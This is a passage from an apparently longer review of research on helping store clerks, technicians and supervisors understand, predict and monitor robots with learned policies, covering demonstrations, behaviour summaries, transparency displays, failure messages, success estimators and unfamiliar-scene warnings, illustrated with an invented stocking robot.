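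After seeing the robot take the 6-step detour in the example, a learner knows that the robot is penalised for crossing mud but may think the penalty is 10, and so would expect it to take 4 extra steps to avoid a patch elsewhere. Seeing it drive straight through surprises the learner and corrects the belief.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with their earlier one in a study of 216 people. With the new method, the share of correct predictions rose from 37% to 44% on hard tests but fell from 90% to 83% on easy ones, with no significant difference overall. People also reported more mental effort with the new method. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. Teaching about fewer features at first and adding the rest later had no effect, perhaps because each game had only three features.

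This trade-off would be bad for a clerk who met the easy situations every night, but it might suit a technician who gets called only when something unusual has happened.

### Adding tests and feedback

The methods described so far fix the lesson in advance, so a learner who misunderstands the first demonstration carries the mistake into the later ones. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests during the lesson and used the answers to update the model of the learner.

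The model consists of many possible beliefs about the weights, each with a probability that the learner holds it. When the learner sees a demonstration, the probability rises for beliefs that fit it and falls for the others, with the largest falls for those that fit worst. A wrong answer in a test changes the probabilities in the same way, but towards the mistaken belief that the learner seems to hold. For example, if the learner predicts that the robot will drive through mud when it would go around, beliefs in which the penalty for crossing mud is small become more likely.

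Each lesson covers a few related facts, such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud. The learner watches demonstrations and then takes a test. After a wrong answer, the program shows the correct path beside the learner's, gives a simpler demonstration of the point the learner missed, and tests that point again. If the learner is still wrong, the program keeps testing and correcting until the learner gets a test right.

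After excluding two of 206 people, the study had three equal groups totalling 204. It scored their predictions in new layouts by regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the robot's own path, so a perfect prediction has a regret of 0.

| Group | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, plus further demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

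Regret was 43% lower with the full method than with demonstrations alone, although the typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two games, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we can't tell from the study how much the further demonstrations and tests added to simple corrections. In the harder game, the middle group found the lessons less usable than people who had no tests did. Some wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, and it is probably frustrating to learn that you are wrong and then get no more help.

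The three groups rated their own understanding about equally. A trainer who asks clerks whether they feel ready for their first night alone could therefore miss a difference in how well they predict what the robot will do.

### Explaining one's reasoning and correcting mistakes

Schoolteachers sometimes have pupils explain their answers or find the error in a wrong solution. Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), tried both techniques with two simulated robots in grid worlds. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations, took tests in the same layouts and received corrections. The 14 people in the control group only predicted the robot's path, while another 13 also explained their prediction in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan took the wrong paths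 from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' earlier data.

Everyone took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. The abstract reports that viewing wrong demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning help people remember the robot's policy, but the statistical tests do not support this. The table gives their p-values, meaning the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the teaching method had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

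| Measure | Same day | A day later | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct predictions | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Regret | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The averages did move in the direction the abstract describes. The control group made fewer correct predictions on the second test than on the first, while the other two groups made more. But the group that explained its predictions, whose regret fell most, had only eight members left by then. Narayan acknowledges the small sample and estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The techniques also had no significant effect on how much people thought they had learned or how taxing they found it. For now, the case for using these techniques with robot operators depends on results from classrooms.

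Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, as Lee and colleagues had assumed. Two mainly copied what they had seen in earlier demonstrations, and the rest mostly restated the goal, commented on how well they understood, or gave explanations that fitted no category. Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted better. This doesn't show that teaching people to reason that way would improve their predictions, because people who are good at such puzzles may do it anyway. The researchers had also told the participants which features mattered, an advantage few operators have.

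### Showing only the moments that matter

Another approach is to summarise a robot's behaviour in a few short clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the method to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. Their program runs a simulated agent many times and keeps the moments at which its choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

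Here a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action in that situation and then carries on as usual. The maximum and minimum are over all available actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar measure, but subtract the average Q-value instead of the lowest. They call a situation critical if the result exceeds a chosen threshold.

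The choice of measure affects which clips people see. Suppose the hypothetical stocking robot is holding a wine bottle and has four possible actions.

| Situation | Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip: only opening the gripper would drop the bottle | 10, 9, 9, −50 | 60 | 15.5 |
| Bottle slipping: only tightening the grip would save it | 10, −50, −50, −50 | 60 | 45 |

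The measure Amir and Amir use treats the two situations as equally important. Huang and colleagues' measure ranks the slipping bottle much higher, because almost any action there would be a mistake. A clerk would probably rank it higher too, since a firm grip on a bottle is ordinary.

#### What people learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three versions of a program that plays a Pac-Man game, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In each round, 40 people watched five-clip summaries of two versions and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high when the clips showed important moments as when they were the first clips from the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading, apparently because the best player took more risks early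 on. A clerk who judges a robot by its first few minutes could make a similar mistake.

Important moments tend to resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that avoids near-duplicates. In an experiment with 48 people, it made them better at telling the two weaker players apart. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose better after seeing important moments than after seeing random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

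Huang and colleagues studied when people would take over from a robot, which is closer to a supervisor's work. They trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a motorway. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once in 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical moments from each policy, ten random moments, or a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical moments were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but the difference was not significant.

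#### What the clips can hide

The program selects clips using the agent's own estimates of what matters. If a robot did not learn in training that glass breaks, dropping a bottle has no special effect on its Q-values, and the summary may omit the drop. Amir and Amir warn that poorly trained agents may fail to recognise situations that people would consider important.

Huang and colleagues try to turn this into an advantage. If a car's critical moments include no pedestrians, a viewer can infer that the car does not treat pedestrians as important and be ready to take over. But omissions are hard to notice. In another experiment, with 72 people and the video game Pong, the researchers planted errors in the sets of critical moments. People lost trust in the policy when they saw it make a wrong move, but their trust did not fall significantly when a critical moment was missing. Almost half also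 said they would take control in a situation like one they had just seen the policy handle correctly. The researchers concede that their method puts a considerable burden on the user, who has to know the task well and work out what the clips imply about the policy's behaviour in other situations.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that two agents can act alike in important moments and differ widely in others. A summary of the stocking robot's behaviour might show two policies handling bottles equally well, even though one leaves half the soup in the crate.

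### From grid worlds to a robot foundation model

Lee and colleagues' teaching methods all assume that the robot has a reward function with a few features and always takes the best path according to it. A robot foundation model that learned by imitating recordings may have no reward function, and it doesn't always act in the best way. If a clerk applied the inequality to Cowling's motionless arm, she would conclude that the robot's reward function heavily penalizes movement, when the arm was still because of the idle stretch in its training data.

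Randomness also makes it harder to learn from demonstrations. In the grid world, one detour rules out every mud cost below 2. But seeing the stocking robot shelve one jar rules out almost no success rates, because that outcome is only a third more likely if the true rate is 80% than if it is 60%.

No one has a complete list of the features that influence a robot with a learned policy. Lee and colleagues could tell their participants that mud, steps and recharging stations mattered. For a learned policy, the list might include how the camera's height and a shelf's position differ from those in the training data, which few people would think of.

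The methods for finding critical moments carry over a little better to policies learned by imitation. Huang and colleagues also define a situation as critical if the policy gives a few actions much higher probability than the rest. This definition needs no Q-values, only action probabilities, which some policies learned by imitation provide. However, the researchers found this version less reliable, and they recommend their approach for policies whose training rewards acting randomly when the choice doesn't matter. A policy that copies people may strongly favour one movement only because all the demonstrators happened to do it that way.

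Some recent studies still use small worlds. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested how people judge changes to an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava on a grid, with a reward made up of five weights. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model summarise an agent's behaviour from records of 50 runs. (Sahar Admoni is not the Admoni who worked with Lee.) People preferred these summaries to clips of important moments and identified the agents from them at least as well. However, the method needs a description in words of everything the agent sees and does. Simple rules can provide this for a grid, but a real robot would need another model to describe its camera images, and that model could make mistakes.

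#### Methods that start from recordings

Other recent work does not rely on a compact reward function. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a method called Cupid, which estimates how much each training demonstration contributed to a policy's successes and failures. It is meant to help developers choose better training data. A trainer might also use it to show a technician which demonstrations probably caused a strange behaviour, such as an arm that pauses before it moves, but that would be a new use.

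In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) come closer to a summary that a trainer could use. They worked with real robot arms that had learned by imitation to set a table, prepare a tray and put vegetables in a pot. Their program takes recordings of many attempts and uses the policy's internal representation of each moment to group similar stretches, such as reaching for a bowl. It then draws a diagram whose arrows show how often one behaviour followed another and how often each led to success or failure. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, writes the labels. A user can click on a behaviour to watch every attempt that included it.

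In a study, 18 people each analysed 60 attempts at each of the three tasks. They used the diagram for one task, ordinary videos for another, and whichever they preferred for the last, for which 16 chose the diagram. They reported 38% less effort and 40% less time pressure with the diagram than with the videos, and their decisions were about as good. However, they were making a developer's decisions about which demonstrations to collect to improve the robot. The study does not show that the diagram helps anyone predict what a robot will do, or that a night clerk could read it.

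#### A lesson for the invented robot

The easiest part of Lee and colleagues' method to transfer seems to be the cycle of predicting, seeing the result and getting further examples after a mistake. It needs recordings of the robot but no reward function. The manufacturer of the stocking robot could use recordings from its longer jar test. A trainer could pause each clip just after the gripper closes and ask the clerk what will happen next. If she failed to foresee a fall, the trainer could show her two nearly identical clips that differ in how the gripper holds the jar.

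Some failures will have no visible warning, and for those clips the right answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. The trainer should include a few of them, or the clerk may come to believe she can always see a fall coming. The choice of clips also affects how often she expects the robot to fail. If half the clips end with a dropped jar, she gets useful practice at recognising the signs, but the trainer then has to tell her that the robot dropped only 9 jars in 100.

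## What the robot should show and explain while it works

A clerk who has practised on paused clips may recognise a bad grip, but the invented stocking robot keeps moving during a shift. She may be standing behind the arm, and the supervisor of twelve stores has only a camera picture. A screen or a voice could let them know what the robot is doing and why, and what is likely to happen next. It could also explain failures afterwards and answer their questions. But all of this takes attention, and in some experiments extra information made people worse at catching a machine's mistakes.

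### Three levels of information

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of a changing situation. In the theory of the engineer Mica Endsley, it consists of noticing what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, built on this theory to set out what a machine should show its operator. Their model has three levels:

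- Level 1: the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints that shaped it.
- Level 3: a forecast, with the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty.

The table applies the model to one screen of the invented robot, at a moment when the arm is carrying a jar.

| Level | Text on the screen | What it costs the clerk |
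|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying a glass jar to shelf 4. The arm will swing left. | A glance away from the arm |
| 2 | Skipped shelf 3: gap too narrow. | Time to judge whether the reason is right |
| 3, forecast | In tests, 71 of 100 jars reached the shelf and 9 fell. | The effort of turning a number into a decision |
| 3, uncertainty | This shelf looks unfamiliar. | A doubt that she may be unable to settle |

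Chen and colleagues' levels are different kinds of information and, unlike the levels in Endsley's theory, don't build on one another. An operator may not need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A clerk about to walk past the arm needs to know where it will swing and whether the jar may fall, but not why the robot skipped shelf 3. The technician who has to find out why it keeps skipping that shelf needs the reason most.

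The model is meant to help people rely on a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to raise trust, because trust should fall when a display shows that a machine is unreliable. An experiment that measures only trust, or only how often people follow the machine, could therefore make a display that leaves people gullible look better. It is more useful to count separately how often people accept bad suggestions and how often they reject good ones.

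### Showing the current activity

Even a simple display of a robot's current activity can help people who know nothing about the robot. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested such a display with a small tracked robot that searched a pen for humans. The robot was programmed, not trained, to choose among six priorities, such as roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery. The display was a diagram of these priorities with the active ones lit up. Nobody explained the diagram to the observers.

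In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, with or without the display. In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, and the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which group each person belonged to marked the answers from 0 to 6.

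| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accounts, online | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy of accounts, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Felt they understood the robot's objective, online | 68% | 74% |
| Felt they understood the robot's objective, in person | 50% | 89% |

The display made people's accounts much more accurate in both experiments. People who saw the real robot also felt that they understood more with the display, but among online viewers the difference in this feeling could easily be due to chance. A manufacturer that only asked online viewers whether they understood the robot would have missed most of the benefit.

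An average of about 3.5 out of 6 also means that participants still got a lot wrong. Some with degrees in science or engineering thought the robot was making a 3D map or looking for certain colours. One thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from what they can see. A clerk could similarly build a wrong explanation of a robot's behaviour from the price labels on a shelf.

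This display is harder to build for a learned policy. The tracked robot's program chose among six named priorities, so the researchers could show its actual choices. A network trained on recordings contains no such list. The invented robot probably has an ordinary program that runs the policy and decides which crate to unpack and which shelf to visit, and the screen can report those steps reliably. Once the policy starts moving the arm, the manufacturer has to infer what the robot is doing from how the arm moves. It could try labelling movements live with groupings like those in Bauer and colleagues' diagrams, but the label "reaching for a jar" would mean only that the movement resembled earlier reaches for jars.

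### Whether reasons help people catch mistakes

Showing reasons can make people much less likely to accept a bad suggestion. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned. A software agent suggested a change of route whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard. Over three missions, it made 18 suggestions, of which 6 were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from their commander's messages, which reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. At the same time, they had to look for threats on camera feeds and answer questions about the situation.

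The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20, which saw different versions of the suggestions:

| Information shown | Example | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Change of route recommended | 3.25 |
| Suggestion and reason | The same, because of dense fog | 1.14 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the report | The same, from a report one hour old | 2.65 |

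When suggestions came with a reason, people accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones, compared with more than half when no reason was given. A person who knows that a suggestion is meant to avoid fog can recall the commander's message that the fog has lifted and realize that the reason no longer applies.

Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since participants knew that a report was some hours old but not whether it was still accurate. This suggests that adding accurate information can do harm.

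People who saw reasons without the report's age made the fewest mistakes, but they rated the system less usable than either of the other groups did and trusted it less than the group that saw both. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reports these ratings. A manufacturer that chose among the three displays by customer satisfaction would have rejected the one that led to the fewest mistakes.

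How much a reason helps also depends on what else people can see. In the first experiment, participants had no information about hazards on the suggested new route. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues showed hazards on both routes. The reasons then had little effect on how readily people accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. The age of the report still seemed to encourage careless acceptance. For the invented robot, this suggests that reasons help the supervisor most, since the clerk can look at the shelf to see whether there is room for another tin and the supervisor cannot.

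### What forecasts and uncertainty add

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of this kind, all of which added information in steps. Giving reasons usually improved performance, but then adding forecasts and statements of uncertainty had mixed effects.

Mercado and colleagues found the clearest benefit in a study where people directed unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans, one of them recommended by a software agent. The table shows the share of correct decisions, as Bhaskara reports it.

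| Information shown | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good recommendations, but it helped them reject bad ones. This seems to contradict Wright and colleagues' result, because the age of a report also indicates uncertainty. The results may differ because Mercado and colleagues' display left less work to the reader. It showed which factor was uncertain, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, so people knew which part of the plan to question. "One hour old" doesn't tell them that. If this explanation is right, the stocking robot's screen should show "The stock list may be out of date. Check shelf 4 for new products" instead of "Stock list updated 9 hours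 ago."

The other results are less encouraging. In a route-planning task that Wright and colleagues ran in 2015, people who saw reasons and forecasts used more fuel than people who saw only reasons. In a study by Stowers and colleagues, people made the most correct acceptances when they saw reasons, forecasts and uncertainty, but they found that display the least usable. Stowers and colleagues did not report whether either difference was statistically significant.

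Two experiments with a simulated ground robot that accompanies soldiers also gave different results. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. One group saw only the robot's status, another also saw the reasons for its behaviour, and the last saw forecasts and uncertainty as well. The groups did equally well on questions about the situation and reported similar workloads. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasons without forecasts. Selkowitz and colleagues later studied the same robot and found that forecasts did improve people's answers about the robot's reasons and the likely outcomes. When the researchers added uncertainty to the forecasts, the improvement was no longer reliable.

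Bhaskara points out that none of the five studies tested whether the extra information gave people a more accurate mental model, which is how it is supposed to help. People in Wright and colleagues' experiment may have rejected bad suggestions because the reason helped them with that one decision, without learning anything general about the agent. All the agents were simulated, and the information about their reasoning was accurate by design. The results are therefore a best case for a learned policy, whose stated reasons may be wrong.

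### When information becomes a burden

In the studies Bhaskara reviewed, extra information did not usually slow people down or make the work feel harder. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, found a different result with a system that spoke. They had 45 people play a fishing game that imitated the work of coordinating the crew of a naval patrol aircraft. The player gave spoken commands to two simulated drones and received spoken reports from five. If a drone could not drop its line, the report depended on the group the player was in:

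- Low transparency: "Error."
- Medium transparency: "Error, Deployment."
- High transparency: "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait."

Players in the high-transparency group reported a significantly higher workload than those in the low-transparency group, especially in mental effort and time pressure. They did not catch significantly more of the right fish or answer questions about the situation any better. Bond and colleagues think the constant long messages forced players to wait for a gap before they could give a command. The Army's mostly visual displays did not have this effect, perhaps because people can read text when they have a moment but have to listen to speech when it comes.

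The information still had some use. Players with low transparency used more of their bait and hooks than the other two groups, perhaps because they could not tell why a command had failed. The groups had only 14 to 16 people each and the game was hard for novices, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected, and the study is better evidence about the drawbacks of the extra speech than about its benefits.

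For the invented robot, the message about bait is still the best of the three, because the player learns from it what to do next. A spoken message of that length would suit a rare fault that needs an answer, but hearing the robot announce every tin would be exhausting.

### Answers on request

Another way to limit the burden is to let the operator ask questions. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte built a conversational assistant called MIRIAM for people who supervise underwater vehicles. These vehicles are programmed, but they can change their own plans, and they often cannot send all the data their operators want over the slow acoustic link to the surface. An operator can type a question about the battery, the progress of a survey or the time until the vehicle returns. The assistant fills a prepared sentence with the latest data from the vehicle, so it cannot make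 up a battery level, as a language model writing freely might.

The evidence that MIRIAM improves situation awareness is thin. In *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018), 16 people used the assistant beside the usual map and status table during a simulated mission. The researchers paused the mission from time to time to ask them what was going on, and concluded that a combined display and assistant can help operators keep track. But all 16 worked for the company that made the original display, and the study had no comparison group without the assistant. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) acknowledge that the assistant's explanations had "marginally improved" operators' mental models in an earlier study.

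In that earlier study, *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018), explanations worked best when they gave several possible reasons in few words. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report that discusses the study, adds that a high level of detail mattered less. It also cites older research in which explaining why a system had done something increased understanding and trust, while explaining why it had not done something else increased only understanding.

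A clerk might well ask the second kind of question, such as why the robot did not put the soup on shelf 3. A short answer with several reasons could be "The shelf is full, or the robot did not recognise the product." If the manufacturer cannot tell which reason is true, giving both is more honest than picking one. The answer should also tell the clerk how to find out, for example "Check whether there is room", to avoid the kind of ambiguity that misled Wright and colleagues' participants.

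A system that only answers questions can't help people who don't realise they have something to ask. A clerk who wrongly believes that the arm is switched off has no reason to check. MIRIAM therefore also sends warnings without being asked. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes a version in which a warning about a fault stays fixed on the screen while the rest of the conversation scrolls away. The stocking robot should likewise always show whether the arm is active and whether anything is wrong, and the clerk could ask for everything else.

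Bond and colleagues also found a simple way to make spoken commands easier to use. Some players wrote their own commands before the game, within limits set by the software, and the rest learned a standard set. On average, those who wrote their own scored 57% for fishing accuracy, compared with 39% for the rest. They also made fewer speech errors, asked for fewer reminders and felt less frustrated. Writing the commands may have helped them understand what the drones could do. The researchers excluded six people from this group because of technical problems, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller or larger.

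### Explaining a failure

After a robot fails, an explanation has to help the operator decide what to do and correct what she expects of the robot next time. Robb, Liu and Hastie's *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* reports an online study in which people watched short videos of robots failing to complete an inspection. The researchers varied the explanation and measured people's mental models, their confidence in their own understanding and their trust in the robot. Explanations that included the mission's history raised trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate mental model, but only under certain conditions.

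Raising trust straight after a failure is an odd goal. It is justified if the explanation shows that the cause was unusual, such as a blocked aisle, but dangerous if the robot will probably fail again on the next jar. Including the robot's recent failures can help the clerk tell these cases apart, since the clerk should respond differently to "Dropped a jar, the third tonight" than to "Dropped a jar".

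Here are three messages that the stocking robot could show when it gives up on a jar:

> Task failed.

> Could not grip the jar. Left it in the crate.

> The robot could not grip the jar after three attempts and left it in the crate. The same thing happened with the last two jars. The jars need to be shelved by hand, and the gripper needs to be checked for wear.

The robot can usually report what happened more reliably than why it happened. The manufacturer can produce the first two sentences of the last message, and the sentence about earlier jars, from the robot's own record. The advice about the gripper is a guess at the cause. The guess is reasonable if tests have linked repeated failed grips to wear, but the message would be better if it said "may be worn". If the policy fails because the jar's lid reflects the light in an unfamiliar way, the record won't show that cause.

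### Estimating success while the robot works

In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, the success estimates that improved predictions were measured rates, not real forecasts. For the invented robot, the simplest estimate is the product's test result, which is 71% for every jar, however badly the gripper is holding it.

A developer can do better by training a second network on recordings of earlier attempts. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the camera images, or the numbers inside the policy, and produces a probability p that the attempt will succeed. Training compares p with what happened and applies a penalty:

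- −ln(p) if the attempt succeeded
- −ln(1 − p) if it failed

With p = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 for a success and about 2.3 for a failure. Training changes the network to reduce the total penalty, so it learns to avoid being confident and wrong.

An estimate is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, for example if about 70% of attempts succeed when the estimate is 70%. A calibrated estimate is not necessarily useful. Suppose the robot grips 60% of jars firmly and 40% loosely, and successfully shelves 95% of the firmly held jars and 35% of the loosely held ones. Its overall success rate is 71% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 35%). A screen that always shows 71% is calibrated, but the clerk learns nothing from it about the jar in front of her. A screen that shows 95% for a firm grip and 35% for a loose one is also calibrated, and it helps her decide when to stand back.

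The second network needs examples of failure, and the longer jar test provides only 29, of which 9 are drops. The network also learns from the conditions in the recordings. If the cleaner knocks the camera out of position, the policy may start to fail while the estimator, which uses the same camera, still shows 95%.

### Warning that a situation is unfamiliar

A different kind of monitor checks whether the current situation resembles the training data. One common approach turns each camera image into a list of numbers f(x), using part of a trained network, and calculates the distance to the most similar training image:

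d(x) = minimum over all training images xᵢ of ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

A large d(x) means that nothing in the training data looks much like the present scene. Another approach is to train several copies of the policy and compare the movements they produce. If the movements differ widely, the training data probably did not determine what the robot should do. They may also differ when the arm could pass a tin equally well on either side, so a wide difference does not always mean danger.

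The developer then has to decide how large a score should trigger a warning. A method called conformal prediction sets this threshold from ordinary successful runs. The developer records the highest score in each of, say, 99 such runs. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, a new successful run will trigger a false alarm at most 5% of the time, provided it takes place under the same conditions as the 99. The method does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

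Even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most warnings false if failures are rare. For example, a monitor might warn of two out of three drops but also go off in 5% of the attempts in which the robot drops nothing.

| In 1,000 attempts | Drops | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jars | 90 | 60 | about 46 | 57% |
| Soup tins | 9 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |

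A clerk would probably learn to take the warnings about jars seriously and ignore those about tins. Chen and colleagues name frequent false alarms as the most likely reason people stop using an automated system that could help them. The manufacturer could raise the warning threshold for tins and accept more missed drops, since a dropped tin does little harm.

A less familiar scene does not necessarily make the robot more likely to fail. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, shifting the camera by five centimetres reduced most policies' performance far more than a large drop in brightness did. A monitor that compares images might still rate the darker scene as less familiar, and so warn about the lesser problem. The developer should therefore test the monitor on changes known to cause failures as well as on changes that look large.

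Some failures happen in situations that closely resemble the training data. A monitor that measures distance from that data would probably have classified Cowling's motionless arm as normal, because the recordings also began with an arm at rest. A simple timer set from the completion times measured in testing would have caught the fault.

The wording of a warning matters as much as its timing. "Unfamiliar scene" raises a doubt without telling the clerk what to do about it. "The camera view has changed. Check the line on the camera mount" tells her what to check, but the manufacturer should use this wording only if tests show that a moved camera is usually what triggers the warning.

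### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Some robot foundation models can write a plan or a reason in words as well as produce movements. However fluent the reason is, it may have little to do with what causes the movements, so it may not explain the learned policy.

Wortham and colleagues' display showed the choices that the program was making, so its information was accurate by construction. MIRIAM's reasons came from an expert who watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* presents this as an advantage, because the method works with any control system and could describe deep learning models. But for a learned policy, the method would describe only how the behaviour looks to an expert. For example, an expert who watched Cowling's motionless arm might have said that it was waiting for the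 right moment.

A language model that writes the robot's reasons has a similar weakness. It has learned from text what a sensible reason sounds like, so it may write "The gap is too narrow" when the robot skipped a shelf for another reason. If separate parts of the system produce the words and the movements, nothing guarantees that the words describe the cause. Even when the model writes its reason before the robot moves, the part that controls the arm may make little use of the text.

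Developers can test a stated reason by changing something and watching what the robot does:

- Change the scene. If the robot skips a shelf and the screen shows "Gap too narrow", a tester can widen the gap and leave everything else alone.
- Change the words. If the model writes "Pick up the jar" before moving, a developer can replace "jar" with "tin" and see whether the arm reaches for the tin instead.
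- Change the network's internal numbers. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something people can name, such as the speed of the arm. They then strengthen or weaken a pattern and check whether the movement changes as expected.

The last test guards against the common mistake of assuming that the policy uses the width of the gap to choose a movement just because a researcher can read that width from the network's numbers. The pattern explains the behaviour only if changing the pattern changes the behaviour.

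Because a learned policy does not always act the same way, one trial of each kind proves little. Suppose the robot skips the narrow gap in 8 of 10 attempts and the widened gap in 2 of 10. If the width made no difference, a gap in results at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so there is some evidence that the width is the reason. If the robot instead skipped the widened gap in 7 of 10 attempts, the screen should not give the width as the reason. The tester would also have to repeat the trials after retraining, since a new policy may skip the same shelf for a different reason.

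A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by taking some decisions away from the policy. The invented robot could measure each gap with a separate sensor, and an ordinary program could prevent the policy from starting if the gap is narrower than the tin. The screen could then show "Skipped shelf 3: the gap is 6 centimetres and the tin needs 7", which would be the actual reason. The screen can also give the actual reason when a scanner stops the arm because someone has come too close. For movements that the policy alone controls, the screen can show what the arm is doing and how often such attempts succeed, without giving a reason that nobody has tested.

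## Keeping up with a robot whose behaviour changes

A robot's behaviour can change in three ways after its manufacturer has tested it, and each can make a different belief false.

| What changes the behaviour | Belief that may become false | How the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An operator teaches the robot | It learned what I meant | Try a case that she did not show it |
| The robot goes on learning in use | What worked last week still works | Repeat a few old tasks after each round of learning |
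| The manufacturer replaces the policy | The new version is better, so it can do everything the old one could | Look up her own tasks in a list of changes |

The invented stocking robot has so far learned nothing in the store. To discuss teaching and continued learning, suppose its manufacturer also sells a version that clerks can teach to shelve new products.

### When an operator teaches the robot

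A teacher can't see whether a robot has learned what she meant. Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues studied this problem in *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models* with Rosie, a robot that learns games and tasks from demonstrations and plain-language instructions. Rosie stores what it learns as definitions, so it has no learned policy in the sense used here. In one example, Rosie defines a location as "captured" if it lies below a red block. A person who doesn't know this definition can't tell why Rosie rejects the statement that three locations in a line are captured.

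In an online study, 64 people looked at 12 such misunderstandings and picked the cause of each from a list. In some cases they could ask Rosie questions, such as what a word meant. In others they could see Rosie's labels for the objects and highlight the objects that fitted a term. In the rest they had both aids or neither.

When the cause involved only everyday terms such as colour, people without any aid found it 78% of the time. When a term had a hidden or unusual definition, they did much worse:

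| Aid | Found the cause |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Visual display | 44% |
| Answers to questions | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

Only the two conditions with answers were significantly better than no aid. This may be because an answer gives the rule, while a highlight shows which objects fit the rule at that moment and the person has to work out why. People without an aid were also overconfident. On the hard cases they were wrong 71% of the time, but their median confidence was 4 out of 5.

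A learned policy contains no definitions that its teacher can read, so the teacher depends more on seeing what the robot would do. In *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces*, Willibald, Martensen and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of feedback with a robot arm that sands furniture. The user touches or selects a few points on the object, and the program fits a surface to them, such as a plane or a curved sheet, and highlights the resulting area. If the area is wrong, the user adds more points. At the end, the user can cut out parts that the robot should not sand.

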